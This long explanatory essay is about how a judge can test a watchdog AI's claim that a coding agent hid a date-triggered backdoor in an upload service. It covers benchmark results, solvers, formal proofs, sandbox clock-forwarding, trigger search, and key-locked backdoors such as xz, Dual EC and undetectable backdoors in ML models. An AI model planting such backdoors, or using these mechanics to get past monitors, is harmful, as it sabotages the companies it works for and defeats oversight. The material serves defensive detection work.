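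The designers added backdoors by hand to four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the remote-login server Dropbear, the load balancer Sozu, and dnsmasq, which gives computers their network addresses. The agents received the compiled programs and free tools that translate machine code back into rough, readable code. In most tasks, an agent had to decide whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the location of the function that held it. A few tasks offered three programs and asked which of them had backdoors. The designers also included clean programs to measure false alarms. They didn't try hard to hide the backdoors, and thought a skilled human could find them fairly easily.

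Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page of the company behind the benchmark, covers 33 tasks and 26 models. These are the detection rates for 21 of the models:

| Backdoors found | Models |
|---|---|
| 49% | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 46% | GPT-5.2 Codex (extra-high effort) |
| 44% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 37% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 25–26% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 |
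| 18–21% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) |
| 9–14% | GPT-5.4 (high effort), Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Codex, Grok 4 |
| 2% | GPT-5, GPT-5.4 |

GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors at the setting that allows the most reasoning, compared with 9% in its ordinary form. If a watchdog AI finds nothing, a judge should therefore ask how much reasoning it was allowed to do.

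On clean programs, the models falsely reported a backdoor or another problem 28% of the time. Quesma gives false-alarm rates of 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% for GPT-5.2 Codex at extra-high effort. With at most a few dozen tasks, the true rate behind a 0% score could still be several per cent. Grabowski and colleagues want a practical detector's rate to stay below 0.001%.

The newest models in the ranking are versions of GPT-5.4, and the latest release on Quesma's timeline is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Current models would probably do better. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the 21 by reading the source code, and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos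 5.2 found five.

One BinaryAudit backdoor closely resembles the maintenance route. The altered lighttpd server ran any command it found in a header called `X-Forwarded-Debug` and returned the output with its reply. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes. It first searched the program for suspicious words, without success. It then listed the operating-system functions that each part of the program used, and found that one library used `popen`, which runs shell commands. It traced the call to the function responsible, found that the command came from a header, and confirmed that the main program called this function. The model had some luck, because the function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, had survived compilation and helped it identify the function as suspicious, a clue that a careful attacker would have avoided by choosing a less revealing name.

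### Two wrong verdicts that a test would have corrected

Claude Opus 4.6, the joint leader in the ranking, missed an equally simple backdoor. Computers ask dnsmasq for a network address by sending it a packet with numbered options. Grabowski and colleagues added a new option, number 224, whose contents dnsmasq would run as a shell command. The model found the function and the shell call in it, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running a script when it assigns an address. It moved on without checking where the text of the command came from.

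A test could have distinguished the two explanations. In the legitimate feature, the administrator chooses the script in dnsmasq's settings, and a stranger's packet cannot replace it with another command. A judge could have started dnsmasq in a sandbox, sent it a packet whose option 224 contained a command to write a random string to a file, and checked for the string. The string would have appeared, and dnsmasq would have stopped answering, because the function that the backdoor used, `execl`, replaces the running program with the shell.

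Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It claimed to have confirmed a backdoor in `max-cache-ttl`, an option that administrators can set when starting one of the servers. According to the model, the server ran the option's value as a command, so setting it to `/bin/sh` would start a shell. The source code actually checks that the value is a number and never runs it.

The judge could test this accusation by starting the server with the option set to a command that writes a file, and no file would appear. A failed exploit usually proves little, but this one would refute the accusation because Gemini had named the exact input that was supposed to work. The test would not show that the rest of the server is safe. Even if the code had behaved as Gemini described, the accusation would have been weak, because someone who can choose a server's start-up options can usually already run commands on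 that machine.

### Translating access rules into logic

The opened storage bucket contains no suspicious code to trace. What matters is which requests its access rules allow, taken together. In Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain requests. AWS refuses a request by default, and a matching denial overrides any permission. For a request r, the rule is

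allowed(r) = (at least one "allow" statement matches r) and (no "deny" statement matches r)

This is already a logical formula, so a solver can look for a request that makes it true. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described Zelkova, Amazon's tool for this, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Zelkova translates a policy into a formula for an SMT solver, which can handle text and numbers as well as true-or-false values. Analysts can use it to check whether a policy has a given property, such as letting the public read a bucket, or whether one policy allows more than another. In 2018 it was already running many millions of times a day.

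For the upload service's bucket, let w be the person asking, a the action and f the file. The coding agent's change removed one condition:

```
before:  allow if a is "read" and w belongs to the company
after:   allow if a is "read"
```

The judge wants to know whether the new policy allows any request that the old one refused, so the solver looks for values that satisfy

after(w, a, f) and not before(w, a, f)

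A possible answer is w = an anonymous visitor, a = read, f = `customer-17/contract.pdf`. The judge can send this request from a computer outside the company. The policy covers every possible file name and the solver may have picked one that doesn't exist, so the judge should put a harmless test file in the bucket and request that instead. The live request is still worth sending because another layer of protection, such as a company-wide block on public access, might stop it even though the bucket's own policy allows it.

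If the solver had shown that no solution exists, the judge would have learned that the change let nobody new in under the policy, for any possible request. Solvers can prove such claims much more easily for access policies than for programs, because policies have no loops and store nothing between requests.

A solver also helps with rules that mislead a human reader. A statement that allows everyone except one former contractor looks like a restriction, but it lets anyone else in the world access the data. Policies can also contain dates. If the agent had opened the bucket only from 1 January 2028, an outsider's request would fail today, and a judge who relied on a live test would find nothing wrong. A solver that treats the date as an unknown would return a request and a day in 2028 on which it would succeed.

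A loosened setting sometimes causes harm only in combination with another. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 25 large open-source projects. Claude listed more than 17,000 settings, of which 3,842 concerned security, and found 162 combinations that the software accepted although its documentation didn't explain how they would behave. In one project, one setting required users to prove their identity with a certificate, and another was meant only to delay that check. With both on, the software skipped the check, and nobody had noticed for more than 20 years. A watchdog AI that accuses a coding agent of switching on the second setting would need to show what the two settings do together, because neither looks dangerous alone.

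The same analysis found that OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, had an experimental signature method that was off by default, but a stranger's data could reach 4,500 lines of the method's code before OpenSSH checked whether the method was allowed. A judge who read only the settings file would have wrongly concluded that this code was unreachable.

Logic can also connect a flaw to the network around it. MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel introduced in *MulVAL: A Logic-based Network Security Analyzer* (2005), takes a list of facts about a network and a set of rules about what attackers can do. It then works out how an attacker could move from one machine to the next. For the upload service, a simplified chain might run as follows:

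1. Anyone on the internet can send web requests to the upload server.
2. After 1 January 2028, a web request can run commands on that server.
3. The server can connect to the customer database and holds its password.
4. Therefore, after that date, anyone on the internet can read the customer database.

The judge can check each fact separately. A request from outside can test the first, and the server's settings can confirm the third. Customers need the server's web port, so a firewall that filters by port would leave the maintenance route open. Only a filter that reads the address inside the request could block it. The chain also helps show exploitability, because it identifies something specific the attacker would gain. MulVAL lets an analyst add a hypothetical bug to the facts and see what would follow. This suits delayed harm because the missing step may appear later.

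A judge can't determine from these tools alone whether a permission was a mistake. Companies often make buckets public on purpose, to serve product photos or software downloads, and the solver returns the same result for a bucket of photos as for a bucket of contracts. An accuser who calls the setting wrong needs evidence of what the company wanted. In the upload-service case, the company asked for better handling of failed uploads, which gave the agent no reason to let strangers read the files. A written rule that customer files must stay private would be even better, because the solver could check every future change against it.

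### Making the author prove that the code is safe

A company could also accept an AI's change only if the AI proves it safe. This became more realistic in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years.

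The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Claude turned the project's test programs, each of which exercises part of a library, into mathematical statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives their scope. In outline, each of the 239 statements has the form

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the test program, given x, ends normally

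where ending normally excludes crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

The proofs are far too long for people to read. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a typical one has about 600,000, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software"). A separate program, Rocq, checked them against the statements, so a judge has to trust only Rocq, the statement and the assumptions behind it, not Claude.

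Some failed proofs exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected versions.

A proof of this kind would not have caught the maintenance route, because the upload service doesn't crash when it runs a stranger's command. The company would need a different statement:

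for every request r and every date d, the service never passes text from r to the shell

The coding agent could not prove this about its own change, because a request to `/maintenance` on 2 January 2028 is a counterexample. The claim must cover every date, since a proof that assumed the current date would succeed.

Someone also has to think of the right statement. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that software verification in general requires a person to first specify how the software should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong. For example, a backdoor that sent customers' files straight to a stranger, without using the shell, would satisfy the statement above. The company should write the statement itself, or have someone other than the coding agent write it, because the agent could choose a statement that its backdoor satisfies.

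A missing proof isn't evidence of guilt, because an honest author may be unable to prove that safe code is safe. A company that required proofs would therefore reject some safe code, which may be acceptable for a login system but too wasteful for a page of product photos.

The October proofs also have practical limits. They apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. Checking compiled code avoids the problem that source code may differ from what a company ships, but the same library compiled for another processor has different instructions and needs its own proof. The proofs also rely on a simplified model of Linux and cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so they would not cover an upload service that handled several customers at once in parallel threads.

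## Running the code forward in a sandbox

A company that has no proof that the changed service is safe can still run it as if it were already 2028 and watch what happens. Running code under conditions that stand in for the future is called forward simulation. Testers can also run an AI agent this way, but they learn more about the agent's intent than about its code. The test for the upload service has six steps.

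1. Copy the system. The tester builds one copy with the coding agent's change and one without it, and gives both the same made-up customers.
2. Isolate the copies. Neither can reach the company's network or the internet. Stand-ins inside the sandbox replace the storage bucket, the mail server and any other machine the service needs.
3. Move the clock. Both copies start up on 2 January 2028.
4. Stage the expected circumstances. A made-up customer uploads a fake contract, and a made-up stranger asks the bucket for it. The tester also sends a request to every address at which the server answers, with a harmless command in each header that the code reads.
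5. Record which files change, which programs start and which network connections the service attempts.
6. Compare the records of the two copies.

If the watchdog AI is right, the records should differ in three places:

| Record | With the agent's change | Without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | The server starts a shell, which runs the harmless command | No shell starts |
| Files | The command's output file appears | No such file appears |
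| Network | The stranger downloads the fake contract | The bucket refuses the stranger |

The earlier exploit test checked for one predicted effect, but these records can also reveal effects that nobody predicted. Suppose the agent's change also sent a copy of every upload to an unknown server from 2028 onwards. The exploit test would miss this, but the network record would show the attempted connection. Log times and random session numbers vary between runs of the same program, so the tester should run the unmodified copy twice and ignore the kinds of difference that appear between those two runs.

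Moving the clock alone would not have exposed the maintenance route, because ordinary customers would never send a request to `/maintenance`. The service could run through all of 2028 without starting a shell. The tester has to play the intruder, so the test can't show that a real intruder will come. Similarly, the fake contract shows that the service puts customers' documents where strangers can read them, but not that real customers will upload anything private.

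### Problems with moving the clock

Companies did a great deal of this testing before the year 2000 to find programs that would fail when the date changed. The computer maker Digital published a procedure for its OpenVMS operating system. Testers backed up the disks, disconnected the machine from the network, set the clock forward, ran their tests and then restored the original disks. They disconnected the machine because a time server could reset its clock to the present, or it could pass its false date to every other computer on the network.

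Digital also warned that software licences might expire during the test. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) mentions licence problems too, and recommends using tools that simulate a date because this is much simpler than changing the real clock. An expired licence or certificate can make dangerous code look safe. If the upload service's encryption certificate runs out in 2027, the tester's request may never get through on the simulated 2 January 2028, and the shell won't start. The unmodified copy would also refuse connections, which should alert the tester that the test has failed.

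*Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006), a study of six computer worms, found that malicious programs cause further trouble. One worm, Kama Sutra, deleted files on the third day of every month, but it checked the date only once, 30 minutes after each infection or restart. If a tester infected a machine on 1 January and sped up the clock so that a year passed in an hour, the worm would check the date on 1 January and never again. To see the deletion, the tester would have to restart the machine on the third of a month and let 30 minutes pass.

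Another worm, Sober.X, got the time from internet servers instead of the computer's own clock, so the researchers had to supply a false time source. Tools that simulate a date by intercepting a program's requests for the time can also be bypassed, because Windows keeps the time in a part of memory that every program can read without making a request. Changing the clock of a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) avoids this problem.

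The rest of the environment can also mislead the tester. The Code Red worm checked the date after every attempt to contact another computer, but Crandall and colleagues at first thought it checked only once. No computer answered in their sandbox, so the worm was stuck waiting. Once they faked the replies, the repeated checks appeared.

### Packages set to act in 2027 and 2028

A real case of distant trigger dates became public in November 2025. Pandya (2025) reported in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* that someone using the name shanhai666 had published 12 packages in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, a public library of ready-made code for Microsoft's .NET platform. Three were harmless. The other nine worked as advertised, but each had about 20 malicious lines among thousands of useful ones. Together they had 9,488 downloads.

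Most of the nine packages help an application use a database. On every query, the hidden code compares the current date with one written into the package. One package acts after 8 August 2027, and others act after 29 November 2028. Once a package's date has passed, each query has roughly a 20% chance of immediately shutting down the whole application without an error message. An online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds on average.

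Pandya made the case by printing the code. A judge who wanted to see the shutdown happen could run a small test application in a sandbox with the clock set to 9 August 2027. Only about one query in five would trigger the shutdown, but after 22 queries the chance of having seen none is below 1%. The same 22 queries with today's date should all succeed.

That test would give the wrong answer for Sharp7Extend, the most dangerous of the nine, which targets the controllers of industrial machinery. Its random shutdowns begin as soon as someone installs it and stop on 6 June 2028, so a tester who moved the clock to 2029 would see none. Between 30 and 90 minutes after the program starts, about 80% of its commands to the machinery also begin to fail, without the program reporting an error. Setting the clock ahead before starting the program doesn't shorten this wait, because the countdown begins at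 startup.

For the database packages, people could establish the early links almost two years before the first trigger date. The printed code proves that the hidden code is present. After the trigger date, any query made through the package runs the hidden code without any action by an outsider, but an application that includes the package and never uses it for queries is safe. A run with the clock moved forward can demonstrate what an attacker gains, which is disruption rather than access to data. Intent is hard to doubt, because a database tool has no legitimate reason to shut down its host at random after a fixed date.

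As of December 2026, it is still unknown whether the packages will cause future harm, and the first trigger date is eight months away. Download counts can't be used to predict how many applications will still use the packages by then. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that the packages are no longer available, but taking them off NuGet doesn't remove them from applications that already contain them.

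Acting on an early warning can also prevent the predicted harm. The Sober.X worm was due to fetch new instructions from certain web addresses starting on 6 January 2006. Analysts worked out the date and the addresses months ahead, according to Crandall and colleagues, and the companies that ran the web servers blocked anyone from registering those addresses. Anyone who insisted on proof of future harm would have had to let the worm fetch its instructions.

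### How many runs a search would need

If the accuser names the trigger, the judge needs only a few runs to test the accusation, as in the exploit test of the maintenance route. The judge needs a much larger search if the accuser claims only that the code will do something harmful one day, or if the judge wants to rule out other triggers.

Testing a program on every date in a ten-year span takes about 3,650 runs. At a minute each, one computer could finish in two and a half days. Catching a program like Kama Sutra requires 30-minute runs, which raises the total to 76 days, though many computers could share the work. A trigger that works only during one particular minute is much harder to find. Ten years contain about 5.3 million minutes, so one computer would need ten years to test them all at a minute per run.

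Dates are still an easy case. Suppose the trigger is an unknown 64-bit number in a request. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so testing them all at a million tries a second would take about 585,000 years. Code can also require a combination of triggers, such as a certain day and a certain number, in which case the number of possibilities to test is the product of the two counts.

### Working out the trigger from the code

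The tester can avoid most of this search by solving the conditions that guard the suspect code, as in the static analysis of the maintenance route. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007) built an early system, MineSweeper, that did this automatically. They thought guessing trigger values at random would be "hopelessly inefficient".

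A user of MineSweeper first chooses the kinds of input that might be triggers, such as the clock or network messages. MineSweeper runs the program and uses symbolic execution only for the few instructions that depend on those inputs. Once a solver has found the trigger values, MineSweeper runs the original program again, intercepts its request for the time and supplies the solver's answer, so the user can watch the hidden behaviour happen.

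The NetSky worm attacked only between 6 and 9 a.m. on 26 February 2004. A tester trying every hour of a ten-year period would need almost 88,000 runs. The analysis tool MineSweeper uncovered the attack in nine minutes, after finding that only six branches depended on the clock. Analyzing the MyDoom worm took 28 minutes and turned up 11 comparisons with the date, which revealed two days of attacks and a day on which the worm would stop spreading. The analysis was fast because at most about 0.005% of the instructions in any program tested had to be handled symbolically.

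A recent successor, *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), looks for hidden triggers in the programs of industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. The paper describes malicious code that passes acceptance tests and short simulations because its trigger doesn't occur in them. A controller reads its sensors, runs its program once, sets its outputs and starts again. In one example, a block of code that should only compare two numbers goes into an endless loop if the first number is 12, which stops this cycle, and the operators lose control of the machinery.

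The tool treats every sensor reading as unknown and adds a rule that no loop may run beyond a fixed limit. A solver then searches for readings that break the rule. Any readings it finds are the trigger, and a judge can feed them to the program. If it finds none, the tool tries to prove that the rule holds however long the controller runs, by showing that it holds for the first k cycles and that whenever it has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

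On a public set of 60 programs, the tool found all 30 malicious ones and their triggers, proved 29 of the 30 clean ones safe and could not decide on the last. On 300 programs modelled on a water-treatment plant, it found 149 of 150 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. That result depends on an approximate translation of the code; with a strict translation, the tool found only 75. In a later version of the same collection, it found only 73 of 150, because the solver ran out of time on many new programs with loops that repeatedly square a number. The tool can catch only behaviour that breaks a rule someone has written down.

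Simplifying a program first can help when the solver struggles with it. In *Symbolon*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rewrite difficult passages, for example by giving a loop a fixed length. Across 32 real programs, this let symbolic execution reach about 3.7 times as many lines on average. Because the rewritten program may behave differently from the original, the researchers ran every input they found on the original and counted only the lines it reached there. A judge should also ask for inputs to be tested on the original program. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, describes a tool called Malverse that finds the values that trigger hidden behaviour and builds them into the malicious program. Running the altered program shows the behaviour, but running the original with the same values is better evidence.

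### Forcing a branch to run

A tester who can't find the trigger can use forced execution, which makes the program take a branch whether or not its condition is true. On the upload service, the tester overrides the date check so that a request to `/maintenance` starts the shell in December 2026. The judge then sees what the guarded code would do.

*PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for Python programs. At each branch, it splits the run in two and follows both sides. When a step fails, for instance because a server no longer exists, the system substitutes a made-up result and continues. It also calls functions that the program never called during the run.

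Splitting at every branch quickly becomes unmanageable. One malicious package, disguised as a calculator, had 10,405 "if" statements in a single function. The researchers therefore merge the two sides of a branch where they rejoin in the code. This reduced the average number of processes per package from 955 (excluding extreme cases like the calculator) to 44.

Code may behave differently during a test, so a run that shows no harmful behavior is weak evidence that the code is safe. Of the 2,961 malicious packages that Wang and colleagues studied, 59% checked their environment or the time before acting, or hid their code in functions that an ordinary run doesn't call. A conventional tool that followed a single path through each program detected 45% of the malicious packages, compared with 99.9% for a detector based on PyFEX. The age of the samples explains part of this gap, because most of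 the servers they relied on had shut down and an ordinary run stops when the connection fails. PyFEX exposed about 20 extra statements per package by forcing branches in packages that used evasion, and about 93 by continuing after errors in packages that would otherwise have crashed.

A forced run doesn't show that the branch could ever run by itself. Suppose the coding agent had written this condition:

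```
if day is later than 1 January 2028 and day is earlier than 1 January 2027:
    run task as a shell command
```

Forcing the branch would start the shell, even though the day that would trigger it does not exist. Brumley and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a program attacks only if a scrambled version of its input equals a stored value. A tester can force the attack but may not be able to find an input that causes it, or show that one exists.

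PyFEX can also record behavior in one run that no real computer could produce in one run. For example, one data-stealing program installs itself differently on Windows, macOS and Linux, and PyFEX's merged record shows all three methods. In a 90-day trial on newly published packages, the detector reported 222 as malicious, and 212 were. Some of the ten false alarms arose because PyFEX had called sample attack code in security-testing libraries that would run only if a user chose to run it.

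The judge should treat a forced run as evidence of what the code would do, and then ask for an input that makes the unaltered program do it. Even a possible trigger may never occur. If the code acts only on a computer named `payroll-7`, a solver can supply the name, but only the company knows whether it has or will have such a computer. If the trigger is a future date, it will certainly arrive, but by then people may no longer be running the program.

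Forcing also fails if the guarded code is encrypted and the key is missing, because the computer can't run the code until it is decrypted. Wang and colleagues could still flag some of these programs as suspicious because the programs fetched a key from a remote server, decrypted something with it and ran the result. That shows a judge that the program will run hidden instructions, but not what those instructions do.

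## Backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use

Suppose the coding agent had also put a lock on the maintenance route:

```
when a request arrives at /maintenance:
    if today is later than 1 January 2028
    and "X-Signature" is a valid signature of "X-Task" under key K:
        run the text of "X-Task" as a shell command
```

A key-locked backdoor works only for someone who holds a secret cryptographic key. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a private key produces signatures and a matching public key can only check them. The planter puts the public key, K, in the code and keeps the private key. There is no publicly known practical way to work out the private key from K.

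A watchdog AI can read these lines and explain what they do, but it can't write a request that triggers the backdoor. A solver can still supply the address and the date, but it would have to forge the signature. Forcing the branch would start the shell, but it wouldn't show that any real request could start it.

### Replacing the planter's key

The accuser can still demonstrate most of the mechanism by changing the lock on a test copy.

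1. The accuser generates a new pair of keys.
2. The judge builds two copies of the service in a sandbox and sets both clocks to 2 January 2028. In one copy, the judge replaces K with the accuser's public key and changes nothing else.
3. The accuser signs a harmless command with the new private key, and the judge sends it to both copies.
4. The judge sends the command again to the copy with the new key, this time with a damaged signature.

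| Public key in the code | Signature on the request | Does the command run? |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser's | Made with the accuser's private key | Yes |
| The accuser's | Damaged | No |
| The planter's (K) | Made with the accuser's private key | No |
| The planter's (K) | Made with the planter's private key | Nobody but the planter can test this |

The judge has to infer the last result. The code handles K exactly as it handles the accuser's key, so anyone with the private key that matches K could run commands on the real service. But the planter may have lost that private key, or K may be random digits that never had a matching private key.

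This is stronger evidence than a forced branch, because the signature check runs normally and a real request passes it. It still doesn't show that the check is illegitimate, since many automatic updaters contain their maker's public key and install whatever the maker has signed. The judge also needs to know who holds the private key and whether the company agreed to give them this power.

### The xz backdoor

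JFrog's *CVE-2024-3094 XZ Backdoor* (2024) describes a real backdoor that became public on 29 March 2024. Someone had hidden malicious code in XZ Utils, a data-compression package that major Linux distributions include. The code gave an outsider access through SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, traces what the code did when someone tried to log in:

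1. It looked for a message inside the login key that the visitor presented. SSH accepts a type of key that consists mostly of one very large number, and the message was hidden in that number.
2. It took three values a, b and c from the start of the message and computed a × b + c. If the result was between 0 and 3, it selected one of four commands. Otherwise the code ignored the message.
3. It decrypted the rest of the message.
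4. It checked the message's signature against a public key hidden in the library. The signature also covered a fingerprint of the server's own key, so nobody could record a message sent to one server and use it against another.
5. If everything matched, it obeyed the command. The visitor could log in with any password or run any program on the server.

The planter had hidden the public key by spreading its 456 bits over 456 ordinary-looking instructions.

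Within days, a programmer using the name amlweems published a demonstration called xzbot. Its guide, *Exploration of the xz backdoor (CVE-2024-3094)*, explains how to patch a copy of the malicious library to use the tester's own public key. The tester then starts an SSH server with the patched library and sends it a signed command that writes the current user's name to a file. In the demonstration, the file contained "root", the account with full control of the machine. The attack left no entry in the server's ordinary log.

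The xz key wasn't stored in one place, so xzbot's script supplies a key by patching a function in the library. A patch like this could add the behaviour that the accuser claims to have found, so the judge should compare the original and patched libraries and confirm that the altered function does nothing except supply the key.

After that check, xzbot proved that the library contained a working path from a stranger's login attempt to full control of the machine, and that only the signature requirement blocked it. It couldn't prove that anyone was able to break into an unmodified server, because that takes the original private key. Someone very probably had this key at some point, since people normally generate the private key first and calculate the public key from it. xzbot also couldn't show whether anyone had used the backdoor, or who had planted it.

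A captured message could fill part of this gap. The code decrypts messages with the first 32 bytes of the public key, so anyone who has the library can read a message but can't sign a new one. xzbot includes a decoy server that records attempts to use the backdoor. If the planter had sent the decoy a genuine command, a judge could have replayed it to a copy of the decoy with the same server key and the original library. The signature should still match and the command should run, which would prove that someone had the private key and was trying to use it.

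### Dual EC, a random-number generator with a possible hidden key

The xz code at least contained a recognisable lock. Dual EC contains only two published constants, and nothing about them looks suspicious.

Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. A generator makes them by turning a secret starting number into a long, random-looking sequence. Dual EC is a generator that NIST included in a standard in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, which here means the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation modulo a large prime. Adding two points on the curve gives a third, so 3P means P + P + P. A computer can quickly calculate sP from s and P, even when s has 77 digits. No practical way to calculate s from P and sP is publicly known.

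The constants are two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator's secret state is a number s. Writing x(·) for the x-coordinate of a point, each round computes

s′ = x(sP), the new state

r = x(s′Q) without its first 16 bits, the output

The next round computes the state s″ = x(s′P). An outsider who sees r shouldn't be able to work out s″. But suppose the outsider knows a number d such that P = dQ. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* explains the attack, which Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson made widely known in 2007:

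1. Try every value of the 16 missing bits. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible x-coordinates. About half belong to no point on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates for the point s′Q.
2. Multiply each candidate R by d. For the right candidate, dR = d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P, and the x-coordinate of s′P is the next state, s″.
3. Use each possible state to compute the next output, and keep the one that matches what the generator really produced.

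With the toy values d = 5 and s′ = 7, the output almost reveals the point 7Q. Multiplying by 5 gives 35Q, which equals 7P because P = 5Q. The outsider can then compute every later number the generator produces, including future encryption keys.

Whoever chooses the constants can easily obtain d, for instance by picking a secret number e, publishing Q = eP and calculating d from e. To find d, anyone else would have to solve the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure. The number d exists for any choice of P and Q on this curve, even an honest one, so there is a usable backdoor only if somebody knows d.

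*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) used the substitution method to test how much damage such a person could do. The researchers didn't know d for the standard constants, so they generated their own Q with a known d and put it into four software libraries that encrypt web connections. Some libraries also contained tables of multiples of P and Q that had to be recalculated, and some had self-tests for altered constants that had to be bypassed. The researchers then recorded encrypted connections and recovered the contents.

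The table gives the longest time an attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors, and the number of ordinary server processors that would bring the average time below one second.

| Library | Longest time on the cluster | Processors for a one-second attack |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | About 2 seconds | 16 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| Windows SChannel, using an earlier connection | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
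| Windows SChannel, using one connection | 183 minutes | 106,000 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number and counter known | About 1 second | 3 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only counter known | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

The attack times differ mainly because the libraries reveal different amounts of the generator's output. BSAFE for C reveals at least 31 consecutive bytes per connection. BSAFE for Java reveals 28, so the attacker has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. OpenSSL also mixes the time in microseconds, a counter and a process number into the state, and the attacker has to guess any part of these that is unknown. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83 minutes.

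The officially certified version of OpenSSL contained a bug that shut Dual EC down as soon as it started, so Checkoway and colleagues had to fix the bug before they could attack the library. An accuser who relied on the equations would have correctly identified the weakness in the constants but wrongly concluded that this version of OpenSSL was exploitable. Windows also included Dual EC but did not enable it by default, whereas the BSAFE libraries did.

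Anyone who knows d for the standard constants can therefore decrypt connections from software that uses Dual EC. The experiment can't show that anyone does know d, and Checkoway and colleagues explicitly set that question aside.

A company could have protected itself without knowing the answer, by switching to another generator or by using new constants produced by a procedure that lets anyone check that they were chosen at random. The NIST standard described such a procedure, but it didn't allow products with new constants to receive the certification that many government customers required.

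### Models in which there is no lock to find

It can be even harder to prove that someone planted a backdoor in a trained machine-learning model. The model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The researchers prove that a firm could do this in two ways, each under its own conditions.

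One way to build such a backdoor is to add a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), this works for any training procedure, and no efficient test that only submits inputs and looks at the answers can detect the backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that the check is easy to find for someone who can read the weights. An accuser who found it could replace the key, as xzbot did.

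The other way hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers, and each g is a list of random numbers. g·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The b's are random too, and training sets only the w's.

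An honest firm draws the entries of each g independently from a bell curve. A dishonest one first picks a secret list k, then draws each g so that g·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. To change a decision, the firm submits x + k instead of x. This moves the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of full turns, and so reverses its sign:

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

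Every term changes sign, so the decision does too.

The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions. If they hold, no efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, can distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one noticeably better than guessing. The theorem covers only networks with a single layer of random features like these. It describes what happens as the networks grow, so it doesn't guarantee that tampering with a small one will go undetected.

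A watchdog AI that examines only such a model can't make a useful accusation. If it accuses 5% of honest models, it must also accuse almost exactly 5% of tampered ones, so its accusation shouldn't change the judge's mind. Other evidence, such as a record of how the firm drew its random numbers, could still help.

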